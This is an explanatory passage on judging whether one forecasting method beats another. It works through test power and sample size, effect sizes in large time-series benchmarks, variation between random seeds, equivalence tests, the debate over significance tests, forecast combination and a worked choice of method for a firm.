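Suppose B's expected lead over A is $\delta$ units. Over $n$ origins, the observed lead varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\omega/\sqrt n$, where $\omega^2$ is the long-run variance. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy if the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If $\delta$ is 2.80 standard errors, this happens 80% of the time, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of the time. Setting $\delta=2.80\,\omega/\sqrt n$ and solving for $n$ gives

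$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

The three-month differentials between A and B have a long-run variance of 550, which accounts for the correlation between overlapping forecasts. To reach 80% power, the usual target, the firm would need these test lengths.

| True gap (units) | Share of A's error | Monthly origins | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9% | 12 | 1 |
| 11 | 5% | 36 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 173 | 14 |
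| 2.1 | 1% | 980 | 82 |

Halving the gap quadruples the test length needed to detect it. The top methods in published tables often differ by about 1%, and the firm could never confirm a gap that small on a single monthly series.

With the firm's 12 origins, the test had only a 37% chance of detecting a true lead of 11 units. If the true lead were 5 units, the chance would be about 11%. An observed lead has to reach 13 units to be significant, so if B's true lead were 5 units, any significant result in its favour would show a lead more than two and a half times the true one. Significant leads found in short tests are therefore likely to be smaller when the comparison is repeated.

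Both inputs to the formula, the variance and the gap, are uncertain. Variance estimates for the same 12 differentials ranged from 317, which ignores autocorrelation, to 864, which comes from the two slowest waves. With a gap of 11 units, the firm would need 21 origins under the first estimate and 56 under the second. The *ForeComp* package alone implements at least eight versions of the test that differ in the variance estimate or the critical values. The gap of 11 is also an estimate, and if the true lead were 6 units, the firm would need 120 origins. It is safer to plan the test around the smallest gap that would matter.

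If the test length is fixed, the analyst can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, recommends doing this before deciding whether the test is worth running. For the firm's year of origins, the minimum detectable effect is 19 units, as shown in the first row of the table.

The formula treats the variance as known, which matters little in a long test. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) compared prediction intervals of the right width with intervals that were too narrow or too wide in simulations. At the sample size where a test with known variance has 80% power, the Diebold-Mariano test had 74–84%. A sequential method with a finite-sample guarantee had 12–38%, and needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many forecasts to reach the same power.

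In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) calculated how large a reduction in mean squared error must be to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. He simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts whose errors were correlated over time and with each other. The table converts some of his critical ratios into percentage reductions.

| Correlation between the methods' errors | Correlation between successive errors | 20 forecasts | 40 | 80 | 160 |
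|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. Two methods are much easier to compare when they make large errors in the same months, as the third row shows. The table's figures are optimistic for planning, because if the true reduction equals the one in the table, only about half of test periods will show a reduction that large. Reaching 80% power takes a longer test.

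### A half-percent gain in weather forecasts

Some gaps matter even though a normal test can't detect them. In *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, Geer (2015) removed one of seven satellite instruments of the same type from the forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). He compared 1,885 pairs of forecasts, made with and without it, covering two and a half years. At five days ahead, removing the instrument raised the error in a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns by 0.18 metres, about 0.5%. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.77 metres, so the increase was about 4.5 standard errors from zero.

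About 760 forecasts are needed to detect a gap of this size, according to the sample-size formula, or just over a year at two forecasts a day. To see what shorter tests would have found, Geer cut the period into blocks. Only three of the eight blocks of 230 forecasts showed a significant change, which is close to the 34% that the formula predicts. Two of the 31 blocks of 60 forecasts showed one. In nine of the 31, removing the instrument appeared to make no difference or to improve the forecasts slightly.

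A gain of 0.5% is still worth having in weather forecasting. ECMWF's forecasts improve by about 2% a year, and Geer attributes most of that to a steady flow of small changes. A centre that kept only changes with a statistically significant gain would discard many useful ones. ECMWF routinely tests each change on at least 360 forecasts, which by the same formula is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.7%.

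Seasonal forecasters have far fewer cases, because each year has only one winter and one summer. *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill* suggests that they need about 40 years of past forecasts to detect improvements reliably.

### When every gap is significant

Large machine-learning benchmarks have the opposite problem. Xue and colleagues compared ten models on Alipay traffic and tested the leading model, CrossFormer (MAE 0.279), against each of the other nine with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The table shows five of the nine comparisons, with the gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Xue and colleagues treated a gap below 0.1 standard deviations as negligible.

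| Rival | Rival's MAE | CrossFormer's error is lower by | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.314 | 11% | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.067 |
| PatchTST | 0.299 | 7% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹⁷ | 0.028 |
| iTransformer | 0.301 | 7% | 9 × 10⁻²⁰² | 0.034 |
| DLinear | 0.369 | 24% | 3 × 10⁻²¹² | 0.122 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.675 | 59% | 4 × 10⁻²⁰⁷ | 0.623 |

The p-values don't rank the gaps by size. Chronos-2 is further behind CrossFormer than PatchTST is, but its p-value is much larger, because the Wilcoxon test depends on how consistently one model beats another as well as on the size of the gap. CrossFormer beats PatchTST by a little on almost every series, whereas Chronos-2 beats CrossFormer narrowly on many series and loses badly on others.

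The paper gives the sample size as 232,200, which counts the results of all ten models. Each pair of models has 23,220 matched results, from 1,290 series in 18 settings. The smallest p-value is about the lowest the test can produce with 1,290 pairs, so the researchers probably averaged each series across settings before testing. Either 1,290 or 23,220 pairs is enough to make tiny differences significant. If the standard deviation in Cohen's d is that of the paired differences, the sample-size formula for independent results becomes $n\approx7.85/d^2$, and a d of 0.067 needs about 1,750 results. The firm's 11-unit gap is 0.47 long-run standard deviations, seven times as large by this measure, but 12 origins are too few to confirm it.

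### What an effect size leaves out

Cohen's d is also flawed as a measure of importance, because the standard deviation in its denominator depends on how much the series vary in difficulty. The seasonal naive forecast has more than twice CrossFormer's error, yet its d is only 0.62, a medium effect by most textbooks' standards. In the hardest of the benchmark's eight groups of series, the MAE had a standard deviation of 1.5 and reached 40, while in the easiest groups the MAE rarely exceeded 1. A few very hard series can therefore raise the standard deviation enough to make every gap look negligible.

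An average effect can also hide large differences between groups, so calling CrossFormer and Chronos-2 practically equivalent would mislead almost anyone choosing between them for a particular task. On series with a strong trend, weak seasonality and a regular pattern, which make up about an eighth of the benchmark, CrossFormer's MAE was 0.180 and Chronos-2's was 0.349. On the strongly seasonal series, the two were within 0.004 of each other. Input length also changed which type of model did better. With 96 steps of input, the networks trained from scratch had an average MAE of 0.343, against 0.455 for the pretrained models, but with 1,024 steps the pretrained models averaged 0.245, against 0.299 for the networks trained from scratch.

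Results for household electricity are similar with a different effect size. In *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026) compared nine neural networks on hourly data from 560 London households and 15-minute data from 73 American ones. They report the Vargha-Delaney statistic, $\hat A_{12}$, which estimates the probability that one model has a larger error than another on a randomly chosen forecast window. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and the conventional threshold for a small effect is 0.56.

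For the London data, the statistic stayed between 0.467 and 0.533 for all 36 pairs of models in all 15 combinations of input length and horizon. Even so, 453 of the 540 comparisons remained statistically significant when the researchers resampled whole households to allow for the similarity of windows from the same home. They conclude that the nine models perform nearly equivalently on these households. On the American data, the statistic reached 0.628 for forecasts a week ahead, so the choice of model mattered more there.

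The London conclusion is too strong for at least one pair of models. With a week of input and a one-day horizon, FiLM had an MAE of 0.207 and iTransformer had 0.192, which is 7% lower, but their $\hat A_{12}$ was only 0.525. The standard form of this statistic compares a random window from one model with a separately drawn window from the other, so differences between households outweigh the difference between models. If errors typically varied across windows by a factor of 2.3 above and below the median, and iTransformer's error were 7% lower than FiLM's on every window, the standard form would still give 0.525. Comparing the models on the same windows would give 1.

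The smallest gap that matters depends on the user's costs and should be stated in the units of the data. Suppose a licence for method B costs a firm $1,200 a year more than one for method A, the firm uses 12 three-month forecasts a year, and each unit of error costs $20 in lost sales or storage. B then pays for itself if it lowers the average error by more than 1,200/(12 × 20) = 5 units. If the same licence covered 50 similar products, B would only need to lower the average error by more than 0.1 units. A given gap would have the same standardised effect per forecast in both cases.

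### Share-price forecasts closer than the noise

For daily share returns, the uncertainty is at least as large as the gaps between the leading models. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared six pretrained models with five networks trained separately on each of five US shares. Each model forecast the next 20 business days from each of ten origins, giving about 200 days of outcomes. A pretrained model had the lowest MAE in eight of ten tasks, but the ten tasks are really five, because each share appears twice under two nearly identical definitions of return.

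Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin put the long-run standard deviation of the loss differentials at about the size of the MAE. A 95% interval for a gap would then extend $1.96/\sqrt{200}$, or 14% of the MAE, on either side. The top two models differed by only 0.3% to 2.2% on four of the five shares. They therefore consider many of the differences in rank too small to detect without a much longer test.

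On Apple shares, the pretrained model TimesFM-2.5 had an MAE 14% below that of the runner-up, Chronos, but this lead is doubtful. The paper also compares each model with a baseline that forecasts a return of zero every day. TimesFM-2.5 is 3% worse than this baseline, while Chronos is 0.7% better. These figures imply that the baseline's MAE is 0.0101 in the TimesFM-2.5 row and 0.0122 in the Chronos row. The baseline can have only one MAE over a given set of days, so either the two models were tested on different days or the table contains a mistake.

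Two of the paper's ten one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests against the baseline were significant, both with a p-value of 0.042. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require a p-value of 0.005 or less. The paper describes the two results as exploratory and makes no claim about trading profits, which would also depend on transaction costs.

### Variation between random seeds

Neural networks add a source of noise that more test data can't remove. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different forecasts and errors.

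Physical models have a similar problem. Geer reran the ECMWF system with only a technical change, which altered the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. Over blocks of 60 forecasts, the difference in average error between the two versions ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 metres. The largest difference was about four times the true effect of removing the satellite instrument.

*OrangeTree* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model built from linear and tree-based parts, reports results from five seeds on three datasets. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of runs of each method needed for 80% power, assuming the rival varies as much between runs as OrangeTree does. As with the number of origins, the formula is $15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the gap.

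| Dataset | OrangeTree's MAE | Best rival's MAE | Gap | Standard deviation between seeds | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 48 |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.393 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Weather | 0.262 | 0.267 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1 |

The leads on ETTm1 and the weather data are far larger than the variation between seeds. The ETTh1 lead is smaller than one standard deviation, and the paper presents it as evidence of robustness because the five-seed average is still below the rival's score. Reporting only the best of five seeds would lower the MAE by about 0.008 on average, twice the ETTh1 lead.

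Narrow leads like the one on ETTh1 are common. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026), the proposed model and its closest competing model differ in MAE by 0.000 to 0.005 on six datasets, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.004 to 0.008. The proposed model's MAE is lower on four datasets, equal on one and higher on one.

The noise can also grow with the horizon. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports results from five seeds at each horizon. On ETTh2, the standard deviation of the MAE was 0.004 or 0.005 at the three shorter horizons and 0.013 at 720 steps. One run may therefore be enough to compare methods a few days ahead but not a month ahead.

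When researchers test a new component, they should hold everything else fixed. *DrafTS* (2026) does this for an add-on to existing forecasting models. Within each seed, the versions with and without the add-on use the same data splits, training settings, graphics processor and rule for choosing the final model. Using the same seed for both versions usually cancels less noise than testing them on the same months, because the extra component may change the network's starting weights or the order in which it uses the random numbers.

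Averaging over more seeds doesn't make up for a short test period. Forty-eight runs on ETTh1 would show fairly reliably which method is better on its 120 test days, but anything unusual about that winter would affect all 48. A full standard error for the gap has to include variation both between seeds and over time.

### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, but an equivalence test can show that the gap between them is too small to matter. The analyst sets a margin $\Delta$, the smallest gap that matters, and tests the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least $\Delta$ in either direction. Rejecting it takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to show that the gap is below $\Delta$ and the other to show that it is above $-\Delta$. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval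 for the gap lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

The interval must be for the difference between the methods, not a separate interval for each method, as Jolliffe and Ebert advise in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*. The possible results below use a margin of 5 units, taken from the cost of method B.

| 90% interval for B's lead (units) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
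| 7 to 15 | B is better by enough to matter |
| 2 to 9 | B is better, perhaps not by enough |
| 1 to 4 | B is better, but not by enough to matter |
| −3 to 2 | The methods are equivalent for the firm's purposes |
| −4 to 26 | The test is inconclusive |

The last row shows the firm's actual result at three months, with the small-sample correction. Even if the two methods had tied exactly over the 12 origins, the interval would have run from −15 to 15, so the firm could not have shown that they were equivalent to within 5 units.

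Proving equivalence often takes more data than finding a difference. If A and B were equally accurate, the firm would need about $8.6\,\omega^2/\Delta^2$ origins for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within a margin $\Delta$. With a margin of 5 units, that is about 190 months, or nearly 16 years. The analyst has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any pair of methods is equivalent within a wide enough margin.

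Large benchmarks have enough data for this test, and it would be a better basis for claims of equivalence than a small Cohen's d or an $\hat A_{12}$ near 0.5. With a margin of 2% of the MAE, PatchTST and iTransformer might well pass as equivalent on the London smart-meter data at a one-day horizon with a week of input, since their MAEs were 0.193 and 0.192. FiLM's MAE was 8% above iTransformer's, so that pair would almost certainly fail.

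## Choosing a method when the results are close

The firm can't show that B is better than A at three months or that the two are equivalent, but it still has to issue a forecast next month. A significance test is a way to judge whether the data rule out equal accuracy, whereas the firm needs to know which method will probably have smaller errors.

### Lowest error or significance test

Suppose the firm currently uses A. One rule is to switch to B if B had the lower error over the 12 test origins. Another is to keep A unless a Diebold-Mariano test finds B significantly better at the 5% level, which requires B's error to be more than 13 units lower. The table compares the rules for five possible true gaps, using the test's standard error of 6.77 units. The expected extra error is the chance of ending up with the worse method times the gap.

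| True gap at three months | Lowest error: switches to B | Cost (units) | Test: switches to B | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B better by 11 | 95% | 0.6 | 37% | 6.9 |
| B better by 5 | 77% | 1.2 | 11% | 4.4 |
| None | 50% | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |
| A better by 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 0.3% | 0.0 |
| A better by 11 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

If the five cases are equally likely, the average loss is 0.7 units with the lowest-error rule and 2.3 with the test. Using the test almost never means replacing A wrongly, but it usually means keeping A when B is better. That makes sense for a published claim of progress, where a false alarm misleads many readers, but less sense for a firm that will use one of the two methods either way.

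B's observed lead of 11 units is still a poor estimate of its future lead. Suppose the true gaps between methods like these vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the observed lead $\bar d$ has a standard error of $s$. If both distributions are normal, the expected true lead is

$$\bar d\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

With $\tau=10$ and the small-sample standard error of 8.56, B's expected lead is 6.3 units, and the chance that B is really better is about 84%. The value of $\tau$ is a guess, but B's expected lead would be positive for any other value too, because shrinking an estimate towards zero doesn't change its sign. The firm should compare the 6.3 units with the cost of switching. If B's licence costs the equivalent of 5 units of error, as in the earlier calculation, B is barely worth buying.

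### Armstrong's case against significance tests

In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, Armstrong (2007) argued that researchers should stop reporting significance tests. Of the 12 papers in one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 11 used them. He objected that reviewers and readers misinterpret the results, that journals are biased against non-significant findings, and that researchers usually test a hypothesis nobody believes, such as that car prices have no effect on car sales. He wanted them to report effect sizes, confidence intervals, replications and meta-analyses instead. He also cited a 2003 simulation by Goodwin and Lawton, in which correcting every judgmental forecast for bias gave more accurate results than correcting only when a test was significant.

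Armstrong's main example was the 2005 reanalysis of the M3 competition by Koning and colleagues. The competition's organizers had reported that a combination of three methods had an error 4.7% lower than its typical component. Koning and colleagues wrote that the combination had not been proven statistically better, but they had compared it with its best component. Armstrong replied that forecasters rarely know in advance which component will be best, so they should compare the combination with the typical one. That comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise pick a method blindly. Someone with validation results can usually do better than the typical component, though not as well as the best.

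Keith Ord, Herman Stekler (a co-author of the reanalysis) and Paul Goodwin commented in the same issue. In his reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), Armstrong reported that all three agreed that researchers often misuse significance tests and readers misread them. Two rejected his claim that the tests are unnecessary even when used properly.

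The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. A 95% confidence interval excludes zero exactly when the matching test rejects at 5%, so Armstrong's preferred report includes the test result as well as the size of the gap. He also limited his conclusion to reporting research and allowed that tests might help within a forecasting procedure, for example to decide whether to adjust for seasonality. Whether a test helps in choosing a method is therefore a separate question, which simulations can answer.

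### Simulations of choosing by a test

Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, gave two reasons to expect that the test doesn't help in choosing a method. First, two simple models are unlikely to be exactly equally accurate, so a test that assumes they are favours the benchmark in small samples. Second, comparing errors on held-out data is already a strict way to select a model. In large samples it can be equivalent to the Akaike criterion, which adds a parameter only if it would pass a test at about the 16% level. Adding a 5% test makes the rule stricter still.

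*On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (2018) tested strategies for choosing between a simpler and a more complex model, using 1,000 simulated series for each setting. For each series, the paper compared the two models' mean squared errors on one-step-ahead forecasts of the second half, leaving out the last value. One strategy used the model with the lower error to forecast that last value. Another used the complex model only if its error was lower and the difference was significant in a Diebold-Mariano test.

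In the first design, the simpler model forecast from the last value alone, and the complex model also used the last forecast error. With 50 observations, the test helped when the simpler model was correct or nearly so, provided that its critical values came from a bootstrap. With 100 observations, most of this benefit disappeared. The usual normal critical values are wrong when one model is a special case of the other, and they made the test choose the complex model far too rarely.

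The second design had 48 settings in which neither model was usually correct. With 100 observations, adding the test lowered the error in 34 settings and raised it in 10. The average improvement was only about 0.5%, and it disappeared with 200 observations. The remaining designs imitated UK inflation and US output growth, the latter with a nonlinear model that behaves differently in recessions. The table gives the mean squared errors for the last value.

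| Simulated series | Lowest error | Lowest error plus test | Always the simpler model | Always the complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth, 100 observations (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.113 | 1.112 | 1.115 | 1.133 |
| US output growth, 200 observations (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.037 | 1.044 |
| UK inflation, 100 observations | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.174 | 0.197 |
| UK inflation, 200 observations | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.206 |

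Choosing with the test did slightly better than choosing without it in all four rows, but in three of them always using the simpler model did at least as well. The test helped here because it chose the simpler model more often, and that model happened to forecast better. On the output series with 200 observations, the strategies with and without the test gave different forecasts in 224 cases, and the one without the test was closer in 118 of them.

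Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a test does not systematically improve accuracy. The journal version, *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (2020), reports some gains in small samples but finds that choosing without a test did best in many cases. Their tables show slightly better results for the test than their conclusions suggest. For instance, the 2018 text describes the test as harmful in every variant of the inflation design, but the table shows gains of 1% and 4%. The evidence supports neither banning the test nor requiring methods to pass it. It also covers only squared errors one or two steps ahead, on series whose behaviour never changes, so it is weaker evidence about twelve-month forecasts of real sales.

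*Selecting a model for forecasting* supports looser thresholds for the related choice of which variables to include in a regression. It finds that forecasters should keep a variable if its true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero. A variable whose true coefficient is 1.5 standard errors from zero is therefore worth keeping, but it would pass a 5% test only about a third of the time.

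### Keeping the current method or taking the simplest

Keeping the current method saves the cost of switching, and staff already know where it fails, so there is good reason to require a minimum lead from a new method. It is better to base that minimum on the firm's costs than on the length of the test period. Under the 5% rule, a new method needs a lead of 13 units with 12 origins and about half that with 48, although the cost of switching is the same.

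Simple methods also have an advantage in accuracy, because every parameter a method estimates adds error. Suppose each value of a series is a random shock minus 0.3 times the previous shock. A forecast based only on the last value then has an expected squared error 0.7% above the best possible. Closing that gap takes an extra parameter, and estimating it from 100 observations adds roughly 1%, so the simpler model forecasts better even though it is wrong. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate, so simplicity is a good tie-breaker for eight years of monthly sales but a weak one for a series with 100,000 readings.

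### Averaging the forecasts

The firm can also avoid the choice by averaging the forecasts of two or more methods. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of two forecasts of the same month, the average forecast has the absolute error

$$\left|\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right|=\frac{|e_1|+|e_2|}{2}-s,\qquad s=\begin{cases}\min(|e_1|,|e_2|) & \text{if the errors have opposite signs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

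If B's forecast is 100 units too high and C's is 60 too low, the average of the two forecasts is 20 too high. The two methods' absolute errors average 80, so combining the forecasts lowers the error by 60, the smaller of the two errors. If both forecasts are too high, the combined forecast's error equals the average of their errors, so there is no reduction.

The MAE of an average forecast can therefore never exceed the mean of the two MAEs. At three months, B's MAE is 199 and C's is 203, so their average would have scored at most 201. If B and C had missed on opposite sides at even one origin, both by more than 24 units, the average would have had a lower MAE than B. At twelve months the upper limit is 255, so the average would beat C's 239 only if misses on opposite sides reduced the total absolute error by more than 192 units over the 12 origins. The analyst needs the signed errors to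 check whether the average would have beaten both methods, so the firm should store those as well as the absolute errors.

Armstrong supports combining forecasts with 30 comparisons from earlier studies. The combined forecast had a lower error than the typical component in every one, by 3.4% to 24.2% and by 12.5% on average. For most of the error measures in the list, a simple average can't have a larger error than the average error of its components. It is therefore unsurprising that the combined forecast had a lower error every time, but the size of the gains is still informative.

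It is harder for the average to beat the better of the two forecasts. If both are unbiased and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average has a lower squared error than the better one only if the other's root mean squared error is no more than about 5% higher. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 30%. In *Forecasting*, a review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude that combinations are more valuable when the methods are diverse, so that their errors are not highly correlated. They note that the top entries in the M4 competition combined several methods.

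Recent results for combining forecasts are favourable but uneven. On *fev-bench*, the ensemble of four classical methods scored far above AutoETS, whose skill score was negative because of a few very large errors. Combining gives some protection against such errors. In the 2026 study of UK inflation, adding the forecast based on individual price changes to a combination helped in 2020–2024 but not in the previous five years.

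Equal weights are the sensible default for the firm. It could estimate weights from past errors, but 12 overlapping origins would give very noisy estimates. It should also leave clearly worse methods out of the average, such as the seasonal naive forecast at one month.

### Different methods for different horizons

B has the lowest error at one, three and six months and C at twelve, so the firm could use each where it did best. For its 12 monthly reorders and one yearly contract, with equal costs per unit of error, the weighted MAE would be 155.0, compared with 157.5 for B alone and 158.7 for C alone. Choosing by horizon also means that the weights discussed earlier no longer affect which method is best for the contract.

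Choosing a separate method for each horizon gives more chances to pick one that was just lucky. Quaedvlieg's comparison of direct and iterated forecasts gave quite different results at 19 and 20 months, and a ranking that changes that much between neighbouring horizons is mostly noise. Switching methods can also make the forecasts jump where one takes over from the other, which is awkward for a stock plan.

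Switching methods once, between short and long horizons, is easier to defend than picking a separate winner at each horizon. Beyond some horizon, the baseline may be the right method. In Gogas's study, the model chosen on training data usually beat the baseline up to six months ahead but usually lost to it at twelve.

### Evidence from similar series

If a firm's own data don't show which method is better, it can look at how the methods did on similar series. The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) summarizes a benchmark built for this purpose. Jeremiah Bejarano, a researcher at the office, and six co-authors prepared 25 financial datasets following each market's conventions and ran 12 methods on all of them. The table gives the median scaled error (MASE) and median R² for each family of methods. R² measures the reduction in squared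 error relative to forecasting the historical average, so a negative value means the average did better.

| Type of series | Historical average | Classical | Hybrid | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis spreads | 1.784 / 0 | 0.691 / 0.569 | 0.465 / 0.621 | 0.492 / 0.624 |
| Asset returns | 0.746 / 0 | 0.832 / −0.038 | 0.812 / −0.025 | 0.726 / −0.029 |
| Bank and other indicators | 1.823 / 0 | 0.818 / 0.030 | 0.786 / 0.097 | 0.805 / 0.044 |

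Basis spreads are price gaps between closely related assets, and they tend to widen when funding is scarce. The newer methods forecast them with median errors about 30% below those of the classical methods. The office attributes this to recurring patterns such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter.

For asset returns, the choice depends on the measure. Deep learning has the lowest median MASE, 3% below the historical average's, but by R² all three families do slightly worse than the historical average. MASE favours forecasts of the median and R² favours forecasts of the mean, which could explain the disagreement. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* concludes that returns are nearly unforecastable for every family. The historical average is therefore the better choice for forecasting returns, and it also takes the least computation.

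The results for bank indicators are closer. The office's article reports that deep learning has the best median accuracy, but in its table the hybrid methods have a better median and mean on both measures. The gaps are small and the group has only eight datasets, so a bank supervisor could reasonably choose any of the three families for other reasons.

A benchmark like this is useful for drawing up a shortlist. A family's median is a poor guide to how one method will perform on one series, so the final choice still needs a test on the user's own data.

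### Choosing on earlier data and reporting on later data

The lowest of several errors usually underestimates future error, even with only three candidates. If A, B and C were equally accurate at three months, the lowest of their MAEs would be about 5 units below their true MAE on average. The firm would then probably see a higher error the next year, even though nothing had gone wrong.

The remedy is to choose a method using data from one period and report its accuracy on a later one. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) does this for its regression benchmark, which it fits on data from 2018–2021 and tunes on data from 2022. Costantini and Kunst also score each strategy on a value that played no part in the choice. Decisions about whether to average, which methods to include and where to switch between horizons also belong in the earlier period.

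If the firm uses its test table to choose a method, that table becomes validation data, and the firm needs new outcomes to report accuracy. It already has some for short horizons, because the last origin is the end of month 84 and the sales record runs to month 96. It can score three-month forecasts from nine more origins, the ends of months 85 to 93, and one-month forecasts from eleven more. Twelve-month forecasts from later origins can't be scored yet, because they run past month 96.

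### A decision for two users

The first user, a stock manager, needs forecasts for only the next three months. The manager should average B and C if running both costs little, and otherwise use B. The case against the seasonal naive forecast is very strong, since B's error is 51 units lower at three months. The case for B over A is moderate, with about an 84% chance that B is better. By the same calculation, B has only about a 64% chance of being better than C, so the manager shouldn't pay for B's licence if C is free. A, B and C are all in the model confidence set.

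The manager can check the choice immediately on the nine unused origins. At three months, B's total absolute error over the 12 origins already used is 132 units lower than A's and 48 lower than C's. If A is closer than B by more than 14.7 units on average over the nine new origins, or C by more than 5.3, that method has the lower error over all 21 and should replace B. The manager would switch to C about 30% of the time even if B and C were equally accurate, so a switch wouldn't mean that the first choice was careless. The manager should drop the average if its error over the 21 origins is higher than that of the better single method.

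The second user, a buyer who negotiates the yearly contract and plans stock around it, needs forecasts for the whole year and should use C throughout. C is the only one of the three with a lower error than the seasonal naive forecast at twelve months, and its error is at most 4 units higher than B's at the shorter horizons. Averaging B and C for the first six months might lower the error by a few units, but the table has no columns for months seven to eleven, so the buyer wouldn't know when to switch to C alone.

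The buyer can be fairly confident that C is a safer choice than A or B for the contract, but much less confident that C is better than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's sales. C's lead over that forecast is 13 units, or 5%, but it is based on a single year of outcomes, and the standard test can't measure its uncertainty. The buyer should therefore keep recording the seasonal naive forecast alongside C's.

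The next 12 twelve-month forecasts, made at the ends of months 85 to 96, will all have outcomes by month 108. If the seasonal naive forecast beats C by more than 13 units on average over those 12, it will have a lower error than C over all 24 origins, and the buyer should use it for the contract. B would need to beat C by more than 32 units to have a lower error than C overall. Until then, one bad month is not a reason to change methods unless it has a lasting cause, such as a new competitor nearby.
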